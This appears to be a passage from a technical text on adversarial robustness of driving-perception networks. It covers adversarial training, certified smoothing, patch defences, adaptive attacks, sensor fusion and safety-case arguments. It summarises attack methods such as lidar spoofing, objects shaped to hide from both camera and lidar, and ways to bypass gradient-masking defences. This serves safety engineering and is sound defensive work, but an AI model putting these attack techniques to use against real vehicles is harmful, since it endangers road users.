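At each step, adversarial training runs PGD on every image in a batch against the current network, then updates the parameters using the altered images with their correct labels. In the earlier stop-sign example, the loss was 0.07 on the original photograph and 1.35 after the attack. Ordinary training would gain almost nothing more from that photograph because the loss is already low, but adversarial training updates the parameters to reduce the loss of 1.35. The attack has to run again at every step because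 the updated network has different weak points. With three PGD steps per image, training takes about four times as much computation as usual.

If the software could find the true inner maximum, a small loss would guarantee that no permitted change fools the network on those images. PGD finds a large loss but not necessarily the largest, so researchers measure robustness by attacking the trained network. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack, and found that robust networks need to be considerably larger than networks that only classify ordinary images.

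The RobustBench leaderboard tracks the progress made since then. The table shows its April 2026 results for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones.

| Network | L∞ budget | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
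| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, best | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The best CIFAR-10 network needed 300 million synthetic training images, and an attacker can still make it misclassify about a quarter of the small photographs with changes of at most 8 brightness levels. The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high because it comes from AutoAttack alone, and attacks adapted to the same defence have lowered that defence's CIFAR scores by 2 to 3 points.

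### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate the same network is after ordinary training, so readers can't see how much accuracy was lost by making it robust. Bunzel looked up this figure for nearly all of 186 robust models. The 30 ImageNet models classified 73.12% of ordinary photographs correctly on average, 8.52 percentage points less than their ordinarily trained counterparts. Their error rate was 26.9% instead of 18.4%, an increase of almost half.

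The average accuracy gap between the robust models and their references was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100 for the same L∞ budget of 8/255, although for many of these models Bunzel had to use a similar network as the reference. Only two of the 186 models did better than their reference, by 0.4 points each. Some of the ImageNet references come from older training recipes, and newer ones give higher accuracy, so the gap could be larger for a manufacturer today. But robust ImageNet models have also improved, with average accuracy on ordinary photographs rising from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

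These models classify household objects, animals and the like, so we can't use the figures to estimate how much accuracy a pedestrian detector would lose through adversarial training. But the loss of accuracy matters for a safety argument, because if nobody attacks the car, the manufacturer accepts more ordinary errors in return for protection against inputs that the car never meets. The training is then worthwhile only if it also prevents some natural failures.

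### Whether adversarial training corrects feature relevance

Adversarial training has a mixed record on natural failures. In tests by Ford and colleagues, it helped with most kinds of blur and noise but made the network far less accurate in fog. If the network had learned to weigh features as its designers intended, its accuracy in fog should not have dropped so much.

The choice of perturbation budget helps to explain such results. With a budget of eight levels, PGD can erase the faint outline of the night-time pedestrian described earlier in every training image, so the network learns to give outlines like hers little weight. If she is standing on a zebra crossing, the same budget is too small to remove the stripes. Adversarial training then shifts relevance from her outline, which the designers wanted the network to use, to the stripes, an unwanted cue.

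Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared robust networks with people. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two at a time, and gave each a different label, such as "lion" for one and "garbage truck" for the other. A search algorithm then adjusted the input of an image generator until each classifier gave its own label high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for the resulting 1,008 pictures, with ten judgments per picture.

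Each of the four classifiers was tested on pictures made so that it and one of the others gave opposite answers. Its answer matched an individual person's 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched 85.0–86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because people had to choose one of the two opposite answers and so always agreed with exactly one classifier. The narrow range shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest.

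A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models, which had no role in making the pictures. Their answers matched people's 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These models share a good deal with human vision, but their resistance to small changes has not removed all the differences. Reznik and colleagues recommend measuring robustness and agreement with people separately.

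Adversarial training may not even protect against other kinds of small change. Training against an L∞ budget covers faint changes to every pixel but not a strong change to a few. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a testing framework, argues that a single norm can hide a model's worst failures, so it attacks ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under three norms. In an assurance case, adversarial training is thus mainly evidence about deliberate attacks within the budget used, and any benefit in rain, glare or fog needs to be tested separately.

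### What a certified radius guarantees

Randomised smoothing provides a proof of a network's robustness instead of a measurement. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. The noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the original classifier gives the winning label with probability p₁ on noisy copies, and the second most frequent label with probability p₂. No change to the image with an L₂ length below

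R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can then alter the smoothed classifier's answer. R is the certified radius. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also gives the simpler form for two classes, where p₂ = 1 − p₁ and

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 0.58.

Ford and colleagues used this same expression to estimate the distance from an image to the nearest error, assuming that an ordinary classifier's boundary is flat. A flat boundary is the worst case for a smoothed classifier, so the expression then gives a guaranteed minimum distance.

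The software has to estimate p. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure, in which a first set of noisy copies determines the winning label and a second set gives a lower limit for p at a chosen confidence. If all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 3.8σ. This is consistent with the maximum of around 4σ given in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020). For a camera at 30 frames a second, this would take three million runs of the network per second. With 100 copies per frame, the best possible radius falls to 1.5σ.

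More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. When *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* raised σ from 0.12 to 3.00 on CIFAR-10, the average radius of correctly classified images grew from 0.34 to 1.80, but the classifier labeled fewer images correctly. On ImageNet, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified a correct label against all changes of length less than 0.5 for 49% of the photographs.

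A length of 0.5 is tiny compared with anything that happens to a road sign. Turning one black pixel white already has a length of 1.7. The earlier example of a patch, with 50 × 50 pixels whose values each change by 0.5, has a length of

0.5 · √7,500 ≈ 43.

A shadow is no smaller a perturbation. If it covers 5,000 pixels with a brightness of 0.6 and leaves 43% of their lightness, as in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, its L2 norm is about 42. Since the certified radius is at most 4σ, certifying a radius of 43 would require a σ of about 11. Noise that strong, eleven times the difference between black and white, would leave nothing of the image.

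A small certified radius covers deliberate faint changes to the image and perhaps weak sensor noise. A sticker may still fool the classifier, and an engineer can't use the radius to estimate how likely that is. The smoothed classifier may also abstain when its predictions for the noisy copies disagree, so the car needs a rule for signs the classifier leaves unlabeled.

Engineers can at least target smoothing at the errors that matter most, as *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes. Suppose that with σ = 0.25 the classifier labels 80% of the noisy copies of a sign "stop", 19% "yield" and 1% "speed limit". The certified radius against any wrong label is 0.21. If only "speed limit" would make the car drive on without slowing down, the engineer can use its 1% in the formula instead of the 19% and get a radius of 0.40 against that error.

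### Defences against patches

An adversarial patch can change pixels by any amount but covers only part of the image, so some defences try to find the patch and remove it before the image reaches the network. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause proposed in 2023 to detect patches by their high entropy, meaning that their pixel values are hard to predict from the surrounding ones. Ordinary street scenes also contain high-entropy regions, such as foliage, gravel or a patterned coat. If the filter blanks out a pedestrian's coat, the detector may miss the pedestrian, which is the kind of error the defence is meant to prevent.

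Another approach limits how much of the network's decision any one region can influence. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) let a classifier see only a narrow strip of the image at a time and take a vote over all positions of the strip. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + s − 1 strips of width s. In the worst case, each of these votes moves from the correct label to one wrong label. The result is therefore certain if the correct label leads by more than

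2(m + s − 1) votes.

Suppose a stop sign fills an image 224 pixels wide, the strips are 20 pixels wide, and a 56-pixel sticker covers a quarter of the sign's width. The sticker touches 75 of the 224 strips, so "stop" has to lead by more than 150 votes. If all votes go to just two labels, at least 188 strips must vote for "stop", although each shows less than a tenth of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers, and even two in different places can touch twice as many strips as one. The guarantee would then require a lead larger than the total number of votes.

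The vote also depends on the sign filling the image. A distant sign 30 pixels wide appears in only 49 of the strips. A sticker 10 pixels wide touches 29 of them, so a guarantee would require a lead of more than 58 votes, which the 49 strips showing the sign cannot supply. Strips of this width therefore cannot offer a guarantee for a detector that has to find distant signs in a whole street scene.

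Engineers can also add patches to the training images. This resembles the retraining with random shadows, after which the shadow attack still succeeded on most signs. Patch training may help with attacks and with mud, leaves and real stickers, if the training patches resemble them. Defences that only detect optimised patterns help less with these everyday obstructions because they lack such patterns.

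### Attacks that know the defence

Testing a defence with a standard attack can greatly overstate how well it works, because an attacker who knows the defence can design an adaptive attack to defeat it. For instance, if a filter removes high-entropy regions, the attacker can add an entropy penalty to the optimisation and look for a smoother pattern that still works.

Many defences have failed because they hid the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose the software rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD fails. An attacker can get around this by running the image forwards through the real rounding step but computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. If the defence resizes the image at random, the attacker can average the gradient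 over many random sizes, as in expectation over transformation.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden or misleading gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their evaluations, but these were often weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got around thirteen more defences whose developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

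The table compares AutoAttack with the best known attack on four CIFAR-10 defences from RobustBench.

| Defence | Ordinary images | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, which removes small variations in activations | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
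| ClusTR, a clustering method | 91.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

MeanSparse would rank first in the table on its AutoAttack score, but it drops to second under attacks that replace its hard cut-off with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Stable Neural ODE lost seven points when researchers tested it on adversarial examples made for the network it was built on. Three other listed defences, two of them published at major conferences, do well on ordinary images but are less than 2% accurate under AutoAttack.

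Attacks designed to get past a specific defence (adaptive attacks) can matter even to an engineer concerned only with natural failures such as fog, depending on how the defence works. A filter that reliably removes mud from a sign remains useful even if an attacker can get past it. A defence that only hides the gradient is useless against both natural failures and attacks, because the network still misreads the same images and only the search for them is harder. Adaptive attacks help to distinguish defences that reduce the set of misread images from those that only make these images harder to find.

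### Giving dangerous errors more weight

All the defences above treat images alike, although missing a pedestrian 10 metres away may kill them, while missing one 80 metres away does no immediate harm. Abrecht and colleagues attribute this to two different ideas of risk. Safety engineers define risk as exposure times severity. An ordinary loss function accounts for exposure, because frequent situations appear often in the training data, but it gives each example the same severity. Engineers can correct this by giving severe cases more weight in the loss or by showing them to the network more often.

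Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) chose the first option in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*. They estimate how critical each pedestrian is from the distance d and the time to collision t. To find t, they compute every position the pedestrian and the car could reach and take the first moment at which the two areas overlap. For a person who stands 2 metres from the car's path and could accelerate at 2 m/s², that moment can come 1.4 seconds from now. Time to collision is often calculated by assuming that everyone keeps moving as before, as *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) describes, and this method would treat a person standing at the kerb as in no danger.

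Each quantity gives a score that falls from 1 to 0 as it approaches a chosen maximum:

κ_d = 1 − (d/d_max)² and κ_c = 1 − (t/t_max)².

The combined score, κ = (2κ_c + κ_d)/3, gives the time score κ_c twice the weight of the distance score κ_d. With maximum values of 40 metres and 4 seconds, a pedestrian at 10 metres and 1 second scores 0.94, and one at 30 metres and 3 seconds scores 0.44.

The score then changes the focal loss, a common loss for detectors that reduces the weight of objects the detector already recognises well:

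−α(1 − p)^(2 − κ) · log p.

Here p is the detector's score for the pedestrian and α is a constant. Without κ, the exponent would be 2. For a highly critical pedestrian with κ = 1 and p = 0.8, including κ multiplies the loss by 5. The factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and only 1.1 at p = 0.1. The method therefore gives little extra relative weight to critical pedestrians whom the detector has almost entirely missed, though their loss is already large.

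Lyssenko and colleagues trained two detectors on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. They call a pedestrian critical if the distance is below 20 metres and the time to collision is below 1.7 seconds, roughly the time it takes to brake from 30 mph. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct.

| Detector and loss | Recall, critical pedestrians | Recall, non-critical pedestrians | Precision, all pedestrians |
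|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ordinary focal loss | 88.1% | 44.1% | 78.2% |
| RetinaNet, safety-adapted loss | 90.6% | 43.3% | 77.8% |
| FCOS, ordinary focal loss | 91.8% | 64.9% | 31.6% |
| FCOS, safety-adapted loss | 95.0% | 64.4% | 32.2% |

The improvement came with almost no loss of performance elsewhere, but it is small in absolute terms. Of only 159 critical pedestrians in the test data, RetinaNet missed 15 instead of 19, and FCOS missed 8 instead of 13. Differences of four or five people could easily change with another training run or another set of drives.

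False alarms are harder to assess. Lyssenko and colleagues could not calculate precision separately for the critical zone, because a falsely detected pedestrian has no true distance or time to collision, and they leave this for future work. A version that used distance alone matched the 95.0% recall of FCOS, but its overall precision was 29.1%, compared with 32.2% for FCOS. The car will brake for the additional false pedestrians if they appear right in front of it.

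The experiments included no attacks, so the method addresses natural failures. In principle, a developer could combine it with adversarial training and run the computationally intensive PGD steps only on critical pedestrians. These made up 2.1% of all pedestrians in the test data, so this would take far less computation. It would also leave most ordinary training images unaltered, which might limit the loss of accuracy.

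### Testing where the braking distance is short

The same weighting is possible in tests. *LSM* (2024), a safety score for lane detection, compares the distance over which the network finds the lane with the distance needed for a manoeuvre such as emergency braking. If the detection range is too short, the score depends on the speed that remains after braking over the available distance:

v_r = √(v² − 2ad),

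where v is the initial speed, a the deceleration and d the distance. The formula applies just as well to pedestrians. The next table assumes a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it detects the pedestrian, and ignores reaction time.

| Distance at first detection | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 21 km/h |
| 8 m | 29 km/h |
| 6 m | 35 km/h |
| 4 m | 41 km/h |
| 2 m | 46 km/h |

The car needs about 12 metres to stop, so if it detects the pedestrian 2 metres too late, it hits them at 21 km/h. A further 2 metres of delay adds only 8 km/h to the impact speed. A delay that looks negligible when averaged over all frames can therefore determine whether the car hits the pedestrian.

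Impact speed is a better target for an attack than the number of missed frames. Engineers can search for the scene, or the change to the image, that leads to the highest impact speed. SysAdv, the stop-sign attack designed around the braking distance, came close to this. For natural failures, the search should vary factors such as the position of the sun, the pedestrian's clothing and the parked car she steps out from behind, within ranges that occur on real roads.

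A search of this kind doesn't give a failure rate. To estimate one, engineers need a random sample of critical situations, and 159 pedestrians are too few to support a strong claim. Even if a detector had found all 159, engineers could claim only that it misses fewer than 1.9% of critical pedestrians, with 95% confidence and assuming the cases are independent. To claim fewer than 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 critical pedestrians without a single miss. If 2.1% of pedestrians are critical, that requires recordings of about 143,000 pedestrians.

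### Checks on what the network reports

Software can reject detections that are physically impossible. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) give the example of pedestrians floating in mid-air and recommend plausibility checks on all of the perception network's output.

Such checks often use simple geometry. If an object appears h pixels tall at distance Z, its real height is h · Z/f, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For f = 1,000, a pedestrian whose bounding box is 100 pixels tall at 20 metres is 2 metres tall. If the lower edge of the same box touches the road 60 metres away, it would imply a height of 6 metres, so the object is probably a picture on a billboard, or the box is wrong. Checks over time use similar physical limits, since a real pedestrian does not jump 5 metres between two frames.

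These checks help against false objects, whether an attacker or an ordinary error produced them. They help little when the network misses an object, because there is no report to check. A tracker can flag the disappearance of a pedestrian it was already tracking, but not the absence of one who was never detected. Each check also rejects some real objects. A geometric check can reject a worker on a ladder because he appears to float above the road, and a steep hill distorts every distance that the software calculates by assuming a flat road. A cautious design would therefore respond to an implausible report by slowing down and checking again before discarding it.

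A map can also help check the camera's detections. If the map records a stop sign that the camera misses, the car can still slow down, whether stickers or a branch caused the miss. If the camera detects a stop sign that isn't on the map, the detection is more likely to be false, but the sign may also have been put up for new roadworks. Ignoring a real sign would be dangerous, and stopping for a false one risks a rear-end collision.

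### What a second sensor buys

Abrecht and colleagues list sensor fusion and adversarial training as mitigations for adversarial examples, and note that sensor fusion also helps with unstable predictions and estimating uncertainty. How much it helps depends on what the car does when the sensors disagree.

Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians and report a false pedestrian at 0.1% of empty crossings, independently of one another. The last two columns of the table assume an attack that always fools the camera.

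| The car brakes if | Missed pedestrians | False braking | Missed pedestrians, camera attacked | False braking, camera attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or lidar reports a pedestrian | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 100% |
| Both camera and lidar report one | 2.0% | 0.0001% | 100% | 0.1% |
| At least two of the three sensors report one | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

With two sensors, the designer has to choose which attack remains dangerous. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian behaved as if it followed the first rule. A third sensor largely removes the need to choose, at least in this calculation. But radar and lidar can't read signs, so adding a sensor doesn't help with a hidden stop sign or a false speed limit.

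Real failures are not independent. If lidar also misses a tenth of the pedestrians whom the camera misses, the first rule misses 0.1% of all pedestrians, ten times as many as in the table. Dense fog weakens both sensors, but glare mainly affects the camera, and darkness hardly affects lidar, which provides its own light. To guard against natural failures, engineers should therefore choose sensors that fail under different conditions and measure how often they fail together.

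### Attacks on lidar and on both sensors

A lidar pulse takes about 67 nanoseconds to reach an object 10 metres away and return, so an attacker who fires a laser at the sensor with the right delay can create a point at 10 metres where there is nothing. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found that adding such points blindly was not enough. When they optimised the arrangement of the points against the perception network, the attack created a false obstacle in front of the car about 75% of the time.

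Attacking two sensors separately is difficult because the attacker has to fool both at the same moment and make the errors match. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, avoided this problem by changing the shape of a solid object, such as a traffic cone. The shape determines both which pixels the camera records and where the laser pulses reflect, so a single optimisation can mislead both networks. The attack hid the object more than 90% of the time across several objects and fusion methods. In simulation, a car running industry-grade driving software hit the object every time. The researchers also 3D-printed objects and recorded them with a real camera and lidar.

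Combining camera and lidar therefore does not guarantee protection against a deliberate attack. In the calculation above, an object that both sensors miss defeats all three rules, including the vote of three. But redundancy makes an attack much harder, because a flat sticker is no longer enough. The attacker has to build an object of the right shape and put it in the road, which is more work than leaving a rock there if the aim is only to cause a crash. A driver might also see the object, and someone might find it afterwards.

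The lidar still records the hidden object, because laser pulses bounce off it. The error arises when a network classifies which points belong to an obstacle. With a simple additional rule, the car could brake for any group of points above the road surface in its path, regardless of how the network classifies them. With a lidar that measures every 0.2° horizontally and every 0.4° vertically, a cone 30 cm wide and 50 cm tall returns only about 7 points at 30 metres but about 40 at 12 metres, the braking distance from 50 km/h. The rule would therefore work best at short range, where an error is most dangerous. It would also cause unnecessary braking for spray, exhaust fumes and plastic bags.

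### Monitors and a safe fallback

A run-time monitor checks for signs that the perception network may be wrong, such as an unfamiliar kind of image, high uncertainty or disagreement between sensors. Pavlitska and colleagues list several such measures for unusual road scenes, and recommend robust training and the detection of manipulated inputs to counter attacks. Monitors can respond to failures caused by either, but an adaptive attacker can optimise the input to evade the monitor as well. Natural failures are not optimised in this way, so a detection rate measured on them is more likely to hold on the road, provided the test conditions match those on the road.

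False alarms are a serious problem because a monitor checks so many frames. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly raises an alarm for 0.1% of them does so 108 times an hour. If one frame in ten million contains a dangerous error and the monitor catches 99% of these, it raises about ten thousand false alarms for every correct one. A car that made an emergency stop each time would be far more dangerous than one without a monitor. Raising an alarm only after several suspicious frames in a row reduces the number of false alarms, but the car travels farther before it reacts.

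The consequences of an alarm depend on the fallback. If the car has a driver, the system can ask them to take over, but in the Tesla crashes under investigation, this warning came too late or not at all. At automation level 4 and above, vehicles drive without a person ready to take over, so Pavlitska and colleagues give misclassification caused by adversarial inputs the worst rating for controllability.

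Slowing down delays the car less than stopping. A car that has slowed from 50 to 30 km/h can stop for a pedestrian detected only 10 metres away. Driving at the lower speed for 100 metres adds about 5 seconds. With 108 separate false alarms an hour, the delays would still add up to almost 9 minutes, so the monitor has to raise considerably fewer false alarms than the one in the example.

Gentle braking also protects the traffic behind. In the earlier example, hard braking led to a collision with a second car following one second behind at 30 mph. If the first car instead slows at 2 m/s² and the second driver then brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks from 13 metres to about 9. But gentle braking only works if the alarm comes early. A car slowing at 2 m/s² from 30 mph needs 45 metres to stop, so if the monitor detects the problem 15 metres before the crossing, the car has to brake hard.

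## How adversarial results are used in safety cases, standards and law

A manufacturer must argue that the risk remaining after all of a car's checks is acceptable. The 2017 paper placed adversarial examples under G4, the claim that a network behaves uniformly over critical situations, but did not explain how a test result would support or defeat that claim. Later work, much of it also from Bosch, took up this question.

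### What a test result contributes

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, specify a network by a contract. If an input i satisfies the assumptions A, the network's output M(i) must satisfy the guarantees G. The strict version covers every input:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)), for all i.

Since real detectors make some errors, the paper also defines a version with a probability:

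P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) > required performance.

An adversarial example that satisfies the assumptions refutes the strict version but not the second version, which allows some failures.

Evidence for the second version is a measurement on a sample of inputs, compared with a target value. It supports the claim only if reaching the target on the sample implies the required performance on all permitted inputs. Engineers need a separate argument for that implication, which Burton and colleagues call a confidence argument. They ask four questions about each kind of evidence, and their answers for ordinary test sets are almost the opposite of their answers for one method of verifying robustness.

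| Question | Ordinary test set | Robustness analysis around chosen images |
|---|---|---|
| Can it discover faults? | It gives overall performance but may miss systematic faults, and is poorly suited to robustness | It looks for faults caused by a defined class of perturbations |
| Is the measurement relevant? | Failures show weaknesses on realistic inputs | The link to the required performance is unclear |
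| Is the sample representative? | It probably shares biases with the training data and may lack rare cases | It searches each region exhaustively, but only around the chosen images |
| Can engineers extrapolate from it? | Only as far as the size and distribution of the data allow | The paper finds no clear method |

They also examined how much an ordinary test set can reveal. They trained a small network to detect pedestrians and looked for feature maps that respond to the lower half of the body. A feature map records how active one learned feature is at each position in the image. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 street images from Munich. The ten maps they list were active in 80–85% of cases before the masking and in 5–25% afterwards.

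Burton and colleagues use this result as counter-evidence, which weakens the argument that the test data can reveal a detector's reliance on legs but does not show that the detector is unsafe. If few people in the test set stand behind parked cars, the detector could score well on average and still miss people whose legs are hidden.

The experiment is less informative about feature relevance. The researchers had selected maps that respond to the lower body, so a drop after masking is unsurprising. They do not report how many masked pedestrians the detector missed, a figure that would have shown whether it relied on those maps.

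### From one sub-goal to a list of concerns

Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) listed nine safety concerns in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*. One, brittleness, covers noise, weather and rotated objects as well as adversarial examples. Others include incomprehensible behaviour, unreliable confidence values and performance measures that ignore safety.

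To address adversarial examples, they recommend that engineers first specify a threat model, an assumption about what an attacker can do. They consider direct changes to pixel values a negligible threat, and stickers on objects or on the camera a more realistic one. No threat model is right by default, so engineers have to justify their choice for each system.

A threat model covers only part of this concern. It describes what an attacker could do, but the risk from rain depends on how often it falls and how the detector performs in it. Engineers who exclude faint pixel changes as an attack may still want to test them as a rough substitute for sensor noise, but they then have to justify that substitution.

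Willers and colleagues also leave open how much engineers must do to make a network safe. Many methods produce a score, but engineers often cannot derive the threshold at which a network becomes safe. Willers and colleagues hoped that standardisation would help settle such thresholds.

Abrecht and colleagues expanded the list to fourteen concerns in 2024 and kept brittleness on it. In their stop-sign example, brittleness is the source of the insufficiency and the adversarial patch is the trigger. Removing the patch leaves the detector brittle, so another pattern or a change in the light may still make it miss the sign.

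One of the new concerns Abrecht and colleagues raise is misalignment between what designers intend, what they specify and what the network learns. This concern is closer to the 2017 idea of incorrect relevance than brittleness is, because it includes robust features that the designers never wanted the network to learn, such as zebra crossings in a pedestrian detector. Abrecht and colleagues also note that two networks can perform equally well by their loss functions and still have completely different insufficiencies.

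### A worked argument for a stop-sign detector

Suppose a manufacturer wants to support the claim that, on at most one approach in a million, the car runs a stop sign because a sticker made the detector miss it. The claim covers signs that a driver can still read.

To gather the evidence, engineers photograph 200 stop signs and use white-box access to the detector to design the most harmful sticker they can for each, covering at most 5% of the sign. They then drive towards the altered signs. The detector recognises six of the 200 signs (3%) only when the car is too close to stop.

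To get from this result to the claim, the engineers need three quantities:

P(violation on an approach) = a · m · v.

Here a is the share of stop signs with a sticker of this size, m is the chance that such a sticker hides the sign for long enough, and v is the chance that nothing else makes the car stop, such as a map. Suppose a is 2% and v is 10%. If ordinary stickers were as harmful as the optimised ones, m would be 3% and the car would run the sign on

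0.02 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.00006,

or 60 approaches in a million, which is 60 times the limit. But people do not place stickers to fool a detector. If ordinary stickers were a thousand times less harmful, the rate would be 0.06 in a million, well within the limit. The adversarial test cannot distinguish between these cases.

The engineers can still use it to decide what to measure next. With these values of a and v, the claim holds if m is at most 0.0005, or one ordinary sticker in 2,000. To show this with 95% confidence, they would need to test about 6,000 randomly chosen signs with ordinary stickers and find no such misses.

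The calculation rests on several assumptions, each of which can fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The tested stickers resemble those on real signs | Real ones are larger, or mud and shadows matter more |
| The attack found the most harmful sticker within the limits | A better attack finds a worse one |
| The tested detector and camera match those in the car | A software update or a new lens changes the result |
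| The test covers the distances at which the car has to decide | The car drives faster, or brakes more gently |
| The map works independently of the detector | Temporary signs at roadworks are often missing from the map and may also be harder to detect |

If the contract excluded signs with stickers, the six failures would no longer count against it. This narrower claim would be easier to defend but would cover fewer journeys. The manufacturer would also have to show that the car does not encounter such signs, or that it recognises them and slows down.

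Gauerhof, who co-wrote the 2017 and 2019 papers, writes in her thesis that a safety case should show both that engineers have adequately mitigated the causes of failure and that the residual risk is acceptable. The six failures don't provide a failure rate, but they are useful for showing the first, because engineers can look for a common cause, change the training and repeat the test.

A real approval also combines several kinds of evidence. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, in which the car drives itself but a driver must take over on request. It combines qualitative and quantitative methods to identify hazard scenarios and quantify their uncertainties. Engineers using such a framework could find a possible hazard scenario through an adversarial test, and would then have to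 measure how often it occurs.

### Why a robustness score is not a failure probability

A robustness score and a failure probability measure different things. Let r be the share of images for which at least one permitted change fools the network. Let f be the share of images that the network misreads under the changes that actually occur. If every real change lies within the permitted set, then

f ≤ r,

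because an image that no permitted change can spoil cannot fail under a real one.

This limit is usually too loose to be useful. The best CIFAR-10 network in the previous section's comparison classified 73.71% of images correctly under attack, so r is at least 26.29%. The limit therefore allows a natural failure rate of zero as well as one of 26%.

The score can also rank networks in the wrong order for ordinary driving. In the same comparison, the ordinarily trained network had the worst possible score under attack but made fewer errors on unaltered photographs than the best robust network.

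### Found failures and passed tests

One failure refutes the claim that the detector finds every readable stop sign that has a small sticker on it. Engineers need only confirm that a person can still read the sign and that the test met the claim's other conditions.

How testers found a failure affects how strongly it counts against a claimed failure rate. One miss in a random sample of 1,000 approaches would be strong evidence against a limit of one in a million, but one miss after an optimiser has tried thousands of patterns is compatible with that limit. A miss found by the optimiser still weakens the confidence argument if the ordinary test set had shown no sign of the problem.

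A passed test is worth only as much as its chance of finding a fault. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that the detector has a dangerous weakness to stickers, and their attack would expose such a weakness 60% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the weakness exists is

(0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

If an attack would expose a flaw only 10% of the time, a failed attack lowers the probability of that flaw from 50% to 47%. Patterns designed for another network, like those in the tests on four cars, are this kind of weak test.

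Even if the detector had found all 200 altered signs, the result would not establish the claim in the worked argument. The engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that this attack succeeds on fewer than 1.5% of such signs. With the same values of a and v, and assuming that no ordinary sticker does more harm than the optimised ones, that bound allows up to 30 violations per million approaches.

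### Safety analysis and security analysis

The factor a in that calculation makes sense for stickers that end up on signs by chance, but an attacker can choose to alter a sign at a busy junction. The car industry therefore analyses accidents and attacks with different methods.

In the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) from ISO 26262, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in the relevant situation (exposure) and how well people could control the outcome. The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D carrying the strictest requirements. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. *SAFARI* (2026) notes that the ratings still depend on expert judgement.

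The ASIL rating can depend on how engineers define the driving situation. Suppose that if the detector missed a stop sign, someone could be killed and nobody in the car could prevent it. If the engineers define the situation as "approaching a stop sign", exposure is high and the rating is ASIL D. If they define it as "approaching a stop sign with an adversarial sticker on it", exposure falls to the lowest level and the rating is ASIL A, although the detector and the possible harm are the same.

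*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a functional insufficiency can cause a hazard even in a component that needs only quality management under ISO 26262, so a low ASIL is not evidence that a network is robust.

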